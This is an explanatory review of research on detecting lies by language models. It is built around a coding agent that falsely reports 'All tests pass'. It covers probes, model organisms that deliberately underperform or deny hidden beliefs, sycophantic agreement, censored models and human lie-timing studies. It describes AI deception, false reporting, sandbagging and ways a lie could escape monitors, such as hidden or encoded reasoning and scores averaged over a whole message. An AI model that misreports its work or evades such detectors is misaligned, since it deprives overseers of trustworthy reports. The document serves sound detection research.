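Smith and colleagues take their pragmatic view, on which a belief is whatever helps predict behaviour, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They treat a model as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. Anyone who knows two of the three (belief, desire and action) can often infer the third. If a dog wants food and heads for the kitchen table, it probably believes there is food on the table. This inference is harder with a language model because it is much less clear what the model wants, if it wants anything. A chatbot also does little except produce text, so when it contradicts itself, no further action shows which statement it believes. Coding agents offer better evidence because they also take other actions.

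This account makes it hard to say when a belief is active, because a belief is a pattern across many situations and writing a sentence is a single event. If an agent believes that a test failed, we can predict that it will go back to the failing test and will not release the code. We cannot tell from this belief whether the failure played any part in the computation that produced "All tests pass." Defining a belief as active when the sentence would have been different without it would make a liar's contrary belief inactive, since an agent covering up a failure would have written "All tests pass" after a clean run too. To avoid that result, we would have to ask what else could have changed the sentence, such as a reader who already knew about the failure, and answering that takes several experiments.

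On the rival, representational account, believing something requires an internal structure that stands for it, perhaps a sentence in an inner language. Smith and colleagues think such a structure may be enough for belief but is not necessary. "Active" is easier to define on this account, since the structure is either present in the activations at a given word or absent. Establishing what the structure stands for is harder. Smith and colleagues describe someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no definite answer to whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Similarly, a pattern in the agent's activations might stand for a line of test output, for a fault that needs repair, or for the falsity of the sentence it is writing. Only the last is clearly a belief that what it is saying is false.

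Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, doubt that probes can find a model's beliefs. They trained probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B as it read true and false sentences about animals, companies, chemical elements and other subjects. The probes generally did well on subjects left out of their training, but five of six did worse than chance on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding some negated sentences to the training helped little. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

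Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to label sentences as true or false. It looks for a feature that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as a coherent believer would. On LLaMA 30B it was at most 57% accurate, when the lowest possible score was 50%. A more basic problem is that other properties pass the same test. For any sentence,

$$P(\text{true and commonly believed}) + P(\text{false or not commonly believed}) = 1,$$

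so a probe that had found commonly believed truths would look just as coherent as one that had found truth. Some later probes have done much better, including the one that von Klinski and colleagues trained to work on models playing roles. But a high score on familiar facts cannot rule out that a probe is tracking common opinion.

Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question. A model that has learned only to predict the next word may still need to keep track of what is true, just as an investor who cares only about her returns needs accurate beliefs about companies. But they add that some circumstances put no pressure on a creature to form beliefs, and some discourage it. Whether a model has beliefs could even differ between a coding agent's repair work and its closing report.

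### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers can change the situation and see whether the model's statement changes. They can also give the model a new task that it will handle differently if it holds the belief, or look for the belief in its activations. The table shows what we would expect from the coding agent under each explanation of its false report.

| Explanation | If the user says she has the test log open | If the agent must decide whether to release the code | In the activations as it writes |
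|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing lie | It admits the failure | It probably holds the code back, unless that would expose the lie | The failure is represented and affects the report |
| Habitual false report | It writes the same line | It holds the code back | The failure may be represented but does not affect the report |
| Distorted belief | It writes the same line | It releases the code | The run is represented as a pass |
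| Missing information | It writes the same line | It releases the code | There is no sign of the failure |

No single test separates all four explanations. Telling the agent that the user has the log identifies the knowing lie, and the release decision then separates a habit from a distorted belief. Missing information is the easiest to check, because researchers can read the text the agent received.

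An agent that changes its report for an informed user may still be acting from habit. If graders punished false claims whenever a user had mentioned the log, the agent could have learned a second habit of admitting failure when the log is mentioned. Smith and colleagues see a similar problem with models that refuse harmful requests, since some seem to consider the request carefully while others react to a superficial feature of it. Researchers could reveal the user's knowledge in many unfamiliar ways, for example by having her name the failing test or mention that a colleague has just run the suite. If the agent admitted the failure every time, separate habits would be unlikely to explain it.

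### Gemini told that it is Qwen

Changing the situation may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues used the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The prompts were plain and realistic. One simply named the assistant and its developer and described the assistant as helpful, harmless and honest.

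For comparison, they used scenarios from MASK, in which the model might play a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility beneath the White House. After such a scenario, they wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini almost always went back to its real identity. But when the system prompt had simply stated that Gemini was Qwen, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise without long questioning with convincing evidence, or contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safety training.

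Gemini may only have been following instructions, but Smith and colleagues doubt this. When they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it dropped the identity as soon as they said it could stop roleplaying. It also did not keep the identity of a fictional character or a politician in the same way. They conclude that a plausible prompt can change what the model believes about itself. This evidence does not rule out obedience, however. An obedient model might still keep an identity given by a prompt that never mentioned pretending, because permission to stop roleplaying doesn't obviously cancel such a prompt.

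If Smith and colleagues are right, "I am Qwen" is a sincere falsehood. It resembles a distorted belief, except that a prompt produced it rather than training. The experiment does not settle whether Gemini still had a stored belief that it was Gemini. The two identities were not equally easy to adopt, since the researchers could not easily persuade the model that it was Qwen without the system prompt. Evidence that brought back the old identity may have revived a stored belief or created a new one.

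The same thing could happen in a coding session. Suppose the user wrongly says early on that one test always fails because of a fault in the test machine. The agent may believe the user, ignore that failure, and report that the run passed. A second copy of the model that sees only the log would answer that the run failed. Researchers who took this answer as the agent's belief would mislabel an honest report as a lie.

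### Beliefs that affect other tasks

Someone who believes something will usually act on it even in tasks where nobody mentions it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found no such behavioral evidence strong enough to test whether detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes.

For three of the families, the builders had checked only that the model showed the intended behaviour. These were the password-locked models, a set of models that deliberately underperform, and AuditBench, a collection of models with 14 different hidden behaviours. For another three, the builders had kept some crucial material out of training. One of these models gives hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data, another obeys an encoded instruction while denying it can decode it, and a third underperforms when its input contains phrases related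 to those in its training. Cooney and colleagues think these models could still have learned a general link between kinds of input and kinds of output, without representing any secret.

The best evidence came from the Gender Secret models, which treat every user as a man or every user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Their builders had checked that this assumption affected answers to new questions where gender mattered but was not mentioned. Cooney and colleagues wrote harder questions of this kind. On these, the version trained to treat users as women assumed the user was a man 23% of the time, and a later version trained to treat users as men did so 49% of the time.

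Their own Gender Secret models acted on the assumption more often. Those built on Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60% of the new cases on average, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. Even a perfectly consistent model would not reach 100%, because some questions have a good answer that doesn't depend on gender. They also built models that underperform on maths questions in English. In new tests, which included a hedge-fund interview puzzle that disguised a maths problem in words, these models reasoned about underperforming in 94% of cases on average.

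The maths result is weaker evidence than its higher percentage suggests. The researchers trained these models on written reasoning and kept only examples in which it clearly showed the belief. When a question looked mathematical, a model could therefore have written that it should underperform merely out of habit. Habit is a less plausible explanation when a Gender Secret model chooses feminine forms in a French translation, because the model has to apply the assumption to the grammar of a new sentence.

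Two of the four explanations apply to the Gender Secret models. Their belief about the user is distorted, since training produced it without any evidence about the person. Their denial that they have any information about the user's gender may well be a knowing lie. The translations show that the belief is stored, and the model's written reasoning, which admits the belief just before the denial, is evidence that it is active. A coding agent's closing report rarely comes with such an admission.

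Asking a model about itself is a much weaker check. Many earlier organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and Cooney and colleagues found that the ordinary version of this model confesses to things that aren't true of it. It falsely confessed on at least 4 of 22 questions about hidden goals and similar matters, and on 3 of 11 about deliberate underperformance. On questions about four of the AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed between 17.5% and 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

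Fine-tuning Llama to have a real hidden objective did not make its answers reliable. One such model had learned to exploit the biases of the models that scored its answers. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". It also said that it secretly aimed to take over the world, a goal it had not been trained to pursue. Answers that vary this much with the wording may themselves be learned responses to the question, so a confession may come from another habit rather than from a contrary belief.

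### Inside models that agree with users

Several studies have examined what happens inside a model when it agrees with a user who is wrong. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. The model produces its next word from the activations that have built up at the last position.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) considers a model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model may have learned to please people without distinguishing true claims from false ones, or it may detect the error and agree anyway. In each of twelve open models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much each head's output changed when a user's opinion was wrong instead of right. Pandey then ranked them by how much their output differed between false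 and true statements when no user had expressed an opinion. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads, depending on the model, appeared in both rankings.

Pandey then disabled the shared heads in a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B. The model's rate of false agreement rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging isolated facts hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which normally keeps the model from agreeing. Pandey concludes that these models register that a claim is false even when they agree with it.

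The silencing experiment doesn't quite establish this. The increase in false agreement must come from the 72% of cases where Gemma resisted the user before the heads were silenced, and in those cases the warning had been working. It doesn't show that the warning was also present in the 28% of cases where Gemma already agreed. Pandey's rankings are similarly limited because they average over many prompts. Pandey also uses "lying" as a technical term for a measurable internal difference between true and false assertions, and does not claim to have found intent.

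Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied only multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user added something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They measured how strongly the activations at each layer favoured each of the four answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, no answer stood out in the first half of the network. From about the 17th layer, support rose sharply for the correct answer if the user had given no opinion, and for the user's wrong answer if the user had given one.

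To find out when the opinion took effect, Chen and colleagues copied activations, one layer at a time, from the run without an opinion into the run with one. Copying began to restore the correct answer from around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last position several layers before the model retrieved an answer. A small set of attention heads carried it there. Probes could read the user's answer from these heads' output but were much worse at reading the correct one. Silencing the heads removed most of the false agreement and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. The two other models they tested worked similarly but involved more heads.

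In these cases, the user's opinion seems to redirect the model before the correct answer emerges. The model has learned the answer but does not retrieve it, which is close to what the habit hypothesis predicts. A temporarily distorted belief could also explain this, if the user's confidence changes what the model takes to be true. The finding counts against a knowing lie, but not decisively. Chen and colleagues point out that their layer-by-layer measurement detects an answer only when it is in the form the model uses to produce words. The model might represent the correct answer in another form, or at an earlier word.

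When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original, correct answer and promoted a new one. The model must have represented the correct answer in some form to suppress it. This makes the retraction a better candidate for a knowing lie, although the model could suppress one answer without representing its replacement as false.

Pandey's findings and those of Chen and colleagues may both be right, because Pandey looked for a signal that the user's claim is wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for the correct answer. A person can be sure that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without being able to think of Canberra. Both studies included versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the different results. A direct test would be to look for Pandey's signal only in conversations where the model gives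 way to the user.

Researchers often describe false agreement as an override. According to Pandey, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) traced it to an override by the user's opinion in the late layers of seven models. The word fits best when the model has already computed the correct answer. Pandey cites such a case from Halawi and colleagues, who showed models a series of wrongly labelled examples and found that the middle layers computed the correct label before later heads copied the wrong one. In the runs that Chen and colleagues studied, the correct answer did not lead before the wrong answer did, so "override" may be misleading there.

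*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) offers indirect evidence of suppression in four models that write out their reasoning. Activations were easier to recognise where a model committed to the user's wrong answer than where it committed to the correct one. The difference was 13.5 percentage points in one model and between 3.1 and 6.3 in the others. The paper suggests that suppressing a known answer produces a recognisable pattern, and predicts a larger difference when the model is more confident of the correct answer. But a habit of agreeing could also produce such a pattern, so the difference alone does not show suppression.

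These findings may not apply to the coding agent's report, because nobody told the agent that the tests passed. When a user wrongly says the answer is (B), the model only has to repeat the claim.

### A calculation that left no trace

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined a case in which the falsehood came from the model. They traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking its activations into more readable features and mapping how these features influenced one another and the output. When they gave it a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the model produced an answer and wrote as if it had calculated the cosine, but they found no sign that it had. When the question included a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it.

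The claim to have worked out the cosine could well be habitual. Written solutions to maths problems usually state the result of each step, and Claude may have learned to write such a line whether or not it has done the step. But a speaker makes a habitual false report only when it fails to consult something it knows. Claude may have had no record of how it arrived at its answer, in which case missing information better explains the claim. That explanation fits the coding agent less well, because its log contains the commands it ran and their results.

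The tracing showed no evidence of a knowing lie, which would require Claude to represent that it had not done the calculation. It can't rule one out either, because the method captures only part of what the model computes. Claude's response to the suggested answer is harder to explain as a simple habit, because Claude tailored its intermediate step to fit that answer. It may have been trying to mislead the user, or it may have taken the suggestion as correct and looked for a way to justify it.

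### Denials of facts that a model sometimes states

Open models from Chinese developers often give false accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which usually give the censored version but occasionally tell the truth. They wrote 90 questions on such subjects and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention.

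They asked the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if its answers stated the fact more often than they contradicted it. The model revealed 26% of the facts at first, and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored subjects. The examples did not contain the missing facts, so the model must already have stored most of what it had left out or denied. Censorship training is therefore unlikely to have simply replaced its true beliefs with false ones.

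Some methods made the models more truthful without asking them to be honest. Putting 16 earlier questions and answers into the conversation worked, and even unrelated chat helped. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also worked, as did removing the usual chat format and having the model continue a plain text. This suggests that the false reports are a learned response to a familiar situation, a user opening a conversation with a sensitive question. The response weakens when the situation looks different, whereas a deliberate liar would have no obvious reason to start telling the truth because of earlier small talk.

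DeepSeek R1, a larger censored model, complicates this explanation. In its reasoning, it often noted that the user had already asked a wide range of factual questions, and this seemed to influence its decision to answer the sensitive one. That looks more like a judgement about the user than a reflex. Casademunt and colleagues also found that letting a model reason before it answered made no significant difference to its honesty. Reasoning should have helped if the only problem were that the model answered without consulting what it knew. But the habit might extend to the reasoning, because a model can produce censored reasoning as automatically as a censored answer.

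When researchers presented a model's own answers as another model's and asked it to judge them, it recognised the falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. This is evidence of a stored contrary belief, though being asked to judge the answers may have activated it. When the smaller model was asked directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so the question was no use for detecting falsehoods.

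Probes provide some evidence about the moment when the model gave the false answer. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on pairs of identical sentences, such as one saying that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. One sentence in each pair followed an instruction to be accurate, and the other followed an instruction to give false information. The probes separated true from false in the smaller model's censored answers almost as well as the model's own judgements did, but they did less well on the larger model. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true.

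The two sentences in each training pair were the same, so the probes learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to speak falsely. A model giving a censored answer may therefore be in a similar state to one that has been told to say something false, which would fit a knowing lie better than a habit. But the researchers chose the wording of the instructions partly by how well the probes did on other answers to censored questions. The probes may also be responding to the official tone of these answers, which a model could adopt without any belief about whether they are true.

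Even if the censored models know at the time that they are speaking falsely, the coding agent may not. Censorship training targets particular subjects, so a model has to recognise the subject before it can avoid the truth about it, and recognising the subject may be enough to activate some of the facts. A coding agent can write "All tests pass" out of habit after recognising only that it has reached the end of the job.

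## Why a detector that looks for conflict could miss a habit

Conflict-based lie detectors work only if the speaker has the truth in mind, or is aware of deceiving someone, while making the statement. If a coding agent writes "All tests pass" after recognising only that the job is over, such a detector may have nothing to pick up. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people by measuring how practice affects the time they take to lie.

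### Whether liars call up the truth

Many of these experiments use the Sheffield lie test. Participants press a key to answer simple yes-or-no questions, lying or telling the truth depending on the colour shown on the screen. They usually take longer and make more mistakes when they lie.

Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere, in *Lying relies on the truth*, tested whether people call up the true answer in order to produce a false one. They asked 26 students questions such as "Are you a student?", with the word YES or NO printed above and below the last word, and told them to ignore the printed words. When students had to lie, they made errors on 15.56% of answers if the printed word matched the lie (NO, for this question), compared with 11.19% if it matched the truth (YES). They also took slightly longer, at 1,311 milliseconds compared with 1,289. This suggests that they first found the true answer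 and then reversed it.

In a second experiment, the printed word matched the truth on 75% of trials for one group and 25% for another. The first group had more reason to pay attention to the word, and lied 71 milliseconds faster when it showed the truth. The second group lied only 11 milliseconds faster, a difference that could easily have been chance.

In the first experiment, students lied fastest, at 1,263 milliseconds, when they saw hash signs instead of a word. So a printed truth sped up lying only in comparison with a printed lie. Debey and colleagues reply that hash signs are a poor baseline because they are neither words nor possible answers. A more serious limitation is that the task almost forces people to consult the truth, because a student told to answer falsely has to work out the true answer to know which key to press. The lift inspector who signs every certificate can do so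 without working out whether it is true.

Debey and colleagues think liars both suppress the truth and use it to construct their lies, whereas earlier theories mostly treated it as an obstacle to suppress. If liars do use the truth this way, it could be active in their minds without causing much conflict, so measuring conflict would be an imperfect way to tell whether it was active.

### The extra time that lying takes

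*Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants. All the studies timed responses by computer and compared each person's lies with their own truthful answers. In the 90 studies that supplied average times, lying took 115 milliseconds longer. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average delay was 1.049 times the standard deviation of the delays. If the delays in a typical study follow a bell curve, about 85% of people take longer to lie.

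The extra time people take to lie can come from more than conflict. Suchotzki and colleagues explain that a liar may have to keep the truth in memory, hold it back and switch between honest and dishonest answers, and each of these could take time. The delay is also hard to find outside the laboratory. Two earlier reviews of interview studies found almost no difference in delay between lies and truths. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute this to poor timing, since researchers often used stopwatches and nobody told the speakers to hurry.

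People can hide the delay if they know about it. In 17 studies, participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by slowing down their truthful answers. The average delay fell to 0.128 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Nine of these studies used a test that tends to produce smaller delays, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop. Still, these participants knew the truth and were concealing it, so a missing delay is weak evidence that a speaker has no contrary belief.

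### How practice changes the signal

*The ease of lying* (2011) reported that people who lied often during a test found lying easier, but did not establish whether the change outlasted the frequent lying. *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 42 students and 72 questions about what they had done that day, such as whether they had drunk water. During a training phase, one group lied 75% of the time. They always lied on half of the questions, each asked six times, and lied half the time on the others. Before and after training, they lied half the time on all the questions.

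The table shows how many milliseconds longer this group took to lie than to tell the truth.

| Questions | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered with a lie in training | 111 | No truthful answers to compare | 24 |
| Answered with a lie half the time | 222 | 53 | 180 |

While the students were lying often, lying became easier even on questions they had not practised. Afterwards, most of the delay returned on those questions but not on the practised ones. The evidence for this lasting effect is modest. After training, the delay on practised questions was smallest in the group that had lied often and largest in the group that had mostly told the truth. But the effect of training on the groups' delays was not statistically significant, although its effect on errors was. The final phase also came straight after the training, so the study did not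 test whether the effect lasts a day or a month.

Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, used more practice and fewer items. Their 48 participants saw their own name, birth date and hometown mixed with another person's, and pressed a key for "self" or "other". In the dishonest part of the test, they had to claim the other person's details and disown their own. One group then did 360 dishonest practice trials, trying to answer faster. Their delay on dishonest answers fell from 109 milliseconds to 16, which was no longer statistically significant. A second group was only told to speed up, and their delay fell from 112 milliseconds to 63. A control group's delay did not change significantly. Each group had only 16 people, and the retest again followed the practice directly.

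The practised liars still knew their own names. Their accuracy stayed high, and they would presumably have answered correctly if someone had asked them sincerely afterwards. So practice almost removed the signal but left the stored belief in place.

It is less clear whether the belief was still active during each practised lie. A participant might have recognised her own name as quickly as ever and become better at pressing the other key. Or, with only six details and dozens of repetitions, she might have learned which key went with each detail and stopped thinking about whose it was. Hu and colleagues mixed in trials showing the words "SELF" and "OTHER", which required an honest response, so participants could not simply swap the keys. Participants could still have memorised a response to each name or date. The results from *Learning to Lie* fit memorised responses fairly well, since the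 benefit lasted only for the practised questions. A general skill at suppressing the truth should have helped with the others too.

Lying often might also change what a person believes. Van Bockstaele and colleagues mention people who have told the same lies so often that they take them for the truth. A review, *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory*, lists several experiments on this, including one about childhood events, "Liar, Liar: Consistent Lying Decreases Belief In The Truth". A person who came to believe the lie would have no conflict left to detect.

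Language models have no direct equivalent of the delay, because a standard model does about the same amount of computation for each word whether the statement is true or false. They may also form a habit differently. The participants in these experiments started by lying on instruction, whereas an agent might learn to write "All tests pass" on jobs where it was always true. In both cases, a speaker can know the truth and contradict it without producing the usual sign of conflict.

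### What machine detectors measure

According to Smith and colleagues, to the extent that interrogating people works, it works because liars are more likely to be stressed, although a person can lie without stress. A detector for language models also needs a signal that reliably accompanies lying. Detectors use different signals, so their results for the coding agent's report would differ.

| What the detector uses | Knowing lie | Habitual false report | Distorted belief |
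|---|---|---|---|
| The truth value of the statement, read from activations | False | False if the agent registers the failure, otherwise uncertain | True |
| A state of deceiving, read from activations | A signal, if the lie resembles those in training | Probably no signal | No signal |
| Answers to follow-up questions | A confession or another lie | Probably an admission that the run failed | A repeated claim that the run passed |
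| Consistency with answers given elsewhere | A contradiction | A contradiction | Agreement, if the false belief is present there too |
| The written chain of thought | A plan to mislead, if the agent writes one down | No plan, and perhaps no mention of the result | Reasons for counting the run as a pass, or no mention |

One kind of lie detector is a probe that researchers train on statements they have labelled true or false. It does not need any sign that the model intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues suggest that such a detector might respond even when researchers force a model to output a sentence it does not believe. It therefore has a better chance of catching a habitual false report than a detector that depends on the model being aware that it is deceiving.

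The timing of the detector's reading matters, though. A model processes its own words as it writes them, so once it has written "All tests pass" it may represent the sentence as false, even if it didn't when it chose the words. Before the sentence begins, there is no statement to evaluate, so researchers would have to look for a representation of the failed run and then find out whether it influenced what the model wrote.

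To train a probe that detects when a model is deceiving, researchers use models they have told to be honest or to deceive. The coding agent has no such instruction, and if it is writing from habit, it has not decided to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues warn that even a perfect detector of strategic deception might not respond to reflexes, because the two may have little in common inside the model. A user would therefore be wrong to take a low score as a sign that the tests had passed.

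Follow-up questions can work better on habits than on determined lies, because an agent with a habit is not hiding anything. Smith and colleagues note that models trained to lie often confess readily, so asking "did you just lie to me?" is an effective test. They think this suggests the deception was not very strategic, and they do not expect more powerful models to confess so readily. A detector could therefore score well by catching habits but still miss strategic lies, which matter most.

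The wording of the question can also affect what a detector finds. An agent can answer "Did the last run pass?" by checking the log, but to answer "Did you lie?" it also has to consider what it was doing when it wrote the report. An agent that makes false reports out of habit might answer no because it had no plan to deceive, or yes because it now sees that the report was false. If researchers score its activations while it answers, they may detect a conflict that the question created.

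Consistency checks avoid this problem because they do not depend on what was active when the agent wrote the report. But a contradiction, like the MASK labels, does not show whether the agent lied deliberately or out of habit. The checks also miss a distorted belief if the model still holds it in the conversation used for comparison.

If a false report is a habit, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, would contain no statement of intent to deceive. The agent might write only that the work is finished and that it should now summarise it. But a lie can also leave no trace there, and Smith and colleagues describe how this could become more common. Models may become able to reason more without writing it down, or may write their reasoning in a hidden code or in a form other than ordinary language.

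If researchers use the chain of thought to label training examples, they will label a lie as honest whenever the model's reasoning does not mention deception. Every example labelled as a lie would then contain explicit talk of deception, and a probe might learn to recognise that talk. Such a probe would probably miss both habitual false reports and deliberate lies that the model tells without mentioning deception.

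### An invented conflict score

Suppose a probe measures how far the agent believes "the tests pass" as it writes the sentence. The reading, $r$, runs from −1 for firm disbelief to +1 for firm belief, with 0 meaning that neither is active. When the agent asserts the sentence, the conflict between belief and statement is

$$C = 1 - r.$$

The detector flags a report as a lie if $C$ is greater than 1.5.

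| What lies behind "All tests pass" | $r$ | $C$ | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knowing lie | −0.9 | 1.9 | Yes |
| An honest and correct report | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| A distorted belief | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| A habitual false report | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| A guess by an agent that never ran the tests | 0 | 1.0 | No |

The detector flags the knowing lie but misses the habitual false report, which gets the same score as a guess. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would catch both, but it would also flag habitual reports that are true. Suppose an agent reports success after each of 100 jobs without checking any of the results, and 25 of the jobs failed. Every report scores 1.0, so the lower threshold flags all 100, including the 75 that are correct.

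The flag would be more useful if it were not called a lie warning. Each of those 100 reports lacks support, meaning that there is no active belief in the result behind it. A system could flag reports that score above 1.5 for conflict and those between 0.5 and 1.5 for missing support, then send the second group to someone who can read the log. This would also catch the fault that Frankfurt described, even in reports that happen to be true.

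A reading near 0 alone does not establish that support is missing. The agent might have no active belief about the result, or evidence for success and evidence for failure might both be strongly active and cancel out. The probe might also not work on this kind of text. Researchers could check by replacing the failed run in the log with a passing one and having the agent write its report again. A liar's sentence would stay the same, but its reading should rise from −0.9 to about 0.9. Under a habit, both the sentence and the reading should stay much the same. A distorted belief that counts either run as a pass should give a high reading both times. A probe that gave a reading near 0 even for honest reports on both runs would be useless here.

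The example assumes that an agent writing from habit does not represent the failure as it writes. If the agent still represents the failed run, but the representation has no effect on the sentence, the reading might be −0.6. The conflict score would then be 1.6, and the detector would flag the report. The flag would be a useful warning, but it would not be enough evidence to call the report a lie, because the score measures what the agent represents, not what caused it to write the sentence.

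A knowing lie can also escape if the detector averages its score over a whole message, as one of the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested does. Suppose the agent's report has ten sentences of equal length, nine of them honest with a score of 0.1 and one a lie with a score of 1.9. The average is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 + 1.9}{10} = 0.28,$$

far below 1.5. Scoring each claim separately would prevent this, but it would not help with the habit, whose score is too low even on its own.

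### Deceptions with no common mechanism

A probe trained on some lies can catch others only if they have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues describe an easy case, in which one feature of the activations has to be present whenever the model deceives. A probe could use that feature whether it helps produce the deception or only accompanies it. Smith and colleagues think today's models come close to having another kind of shared mechanism, since the models usually need to write out a complicated deceptive plan to carry it out. However, a model doesn't need a plan to end a job with a stock line.

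At the other extreme, Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only an enormous lookup table, with a stored reply for every question in a large set. Some of the replies would count as deceptive to an outside observer. But the table stores each reply at an address unrelated to its meaning, so learning where some of the lies are would not help a classifier find the rest. The idea comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies.

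No real language model is a lookup table. Smith and colleagues point out that storing GPT-3's replies to all possible inputs would require far more bits than there are atoms in the universe. But they add that a system could work partly this way. A coding agent might interpret test output flexibly while repairing the code, then end the job with something close to a stored reply.

Smith and colleagues also give an example of a pattern with no single cause. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, although the program may have no internal feature that represents a discovered attack and may find each one through a separate search. Smith and colleagues don't think language models are likely to work in exactly this way. The example shows only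 that behaviour can be regular without an internal mechanism that a probe could find.

The default expectation is that simple deceptions have separate mechanisms. "All tests pass", "You're right" and "I read all 240 proofs" could then be three unrelated habits, each with its own cue, and a probe trained on one might miss the other two. But if training rewarded reassurance in many situations, the model might have learned one general tendency to reassure people, which a probe could detect in all three. Researchers could test this by training a probe on one habit and trying it on another. They would need to include true reports made from the same habit, or the probe might learn only to recognise the end of a job.

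A detector with its own source of facts does not need any shared mechanism. Smith and colleagues note that a monitor that knew the right answers could catch false replies even from a lookup table. They think this adds little against a strategic deceiver, because the monitor would catch it only when the deceiver made a mistake. This objection is weaker for the coding agent's report, because the monitor can usually find the answer in the log.

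## How detectors have done on falsehoods that were trained in

No one seems to have published a test of a lie detector on false reports that had first been shown to be habitual. The closest tests use model organisms, which make false statements because of their training rather than a prompt. Several detectors that do well on prompted lies have done badly on these models, although an October 2026 study got better results with probes trained on far more data. The models are an imperfect stand-in for the coding agent because their makers chose training examples in which the model seems to know the truth.

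### From prompted lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared their own follow-up probe, which reads the answer to "did you lie?", with three other detectors. The Apollo probe, an earlier method, reads the statement itself. Another detector uses the answers to 50 unrelated questions. The last is a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's chain of thought and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied.

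The researchers collected prompted lies by giving models trivia questions with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without such an instruction. They collected trained lies by asking each of their 13 organisms about the behaviour it hides and, for comparison, about behaviours it does not have. For example, an organism that treats every user as a woman lies when it denies knowing the user's gender but is honest when it denies knowing their hair colour.

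The table gives the median results for three of the detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
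| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because of how Cooney and colleagues made the organisms. The reasoning in the training examples states the hidden belief, so the organisms learned to write down the evidence the judge needed. The same judge scored only 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers. A coding agent that writes "All tests pass" out of habit would also give the judge little evidence, unless the judge compared the report with the log.

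The Apollo probe still scored a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four (an AUROC of 0.75), even though its balanced accuracy fell to 0.52. Part of the problem is the threshold, which the researchers set so that the probe would flag only 1% of ordinary answers. If the organisms' lies score a little higher than their honest denials but still fall below that threshold, the probe will flag almost none of them. For example, a detector that catches 4% of lies and flags no honest statements has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A better threshold would help, but a developer who doesn't yet have examples of a particular kind of lie has no obvious way to choose that threshold.

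The lower scores could be due to the training or to the kind of lie, since denying a hidden behaviour is different from giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary version of Qwen 3.5 27B the instructions for the gender organisms as a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector scored 0.50 and 0.51 on these prompted lies, so they do badly on this kind of denial even without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning is a better explanation for its lower score on the trained organisms.

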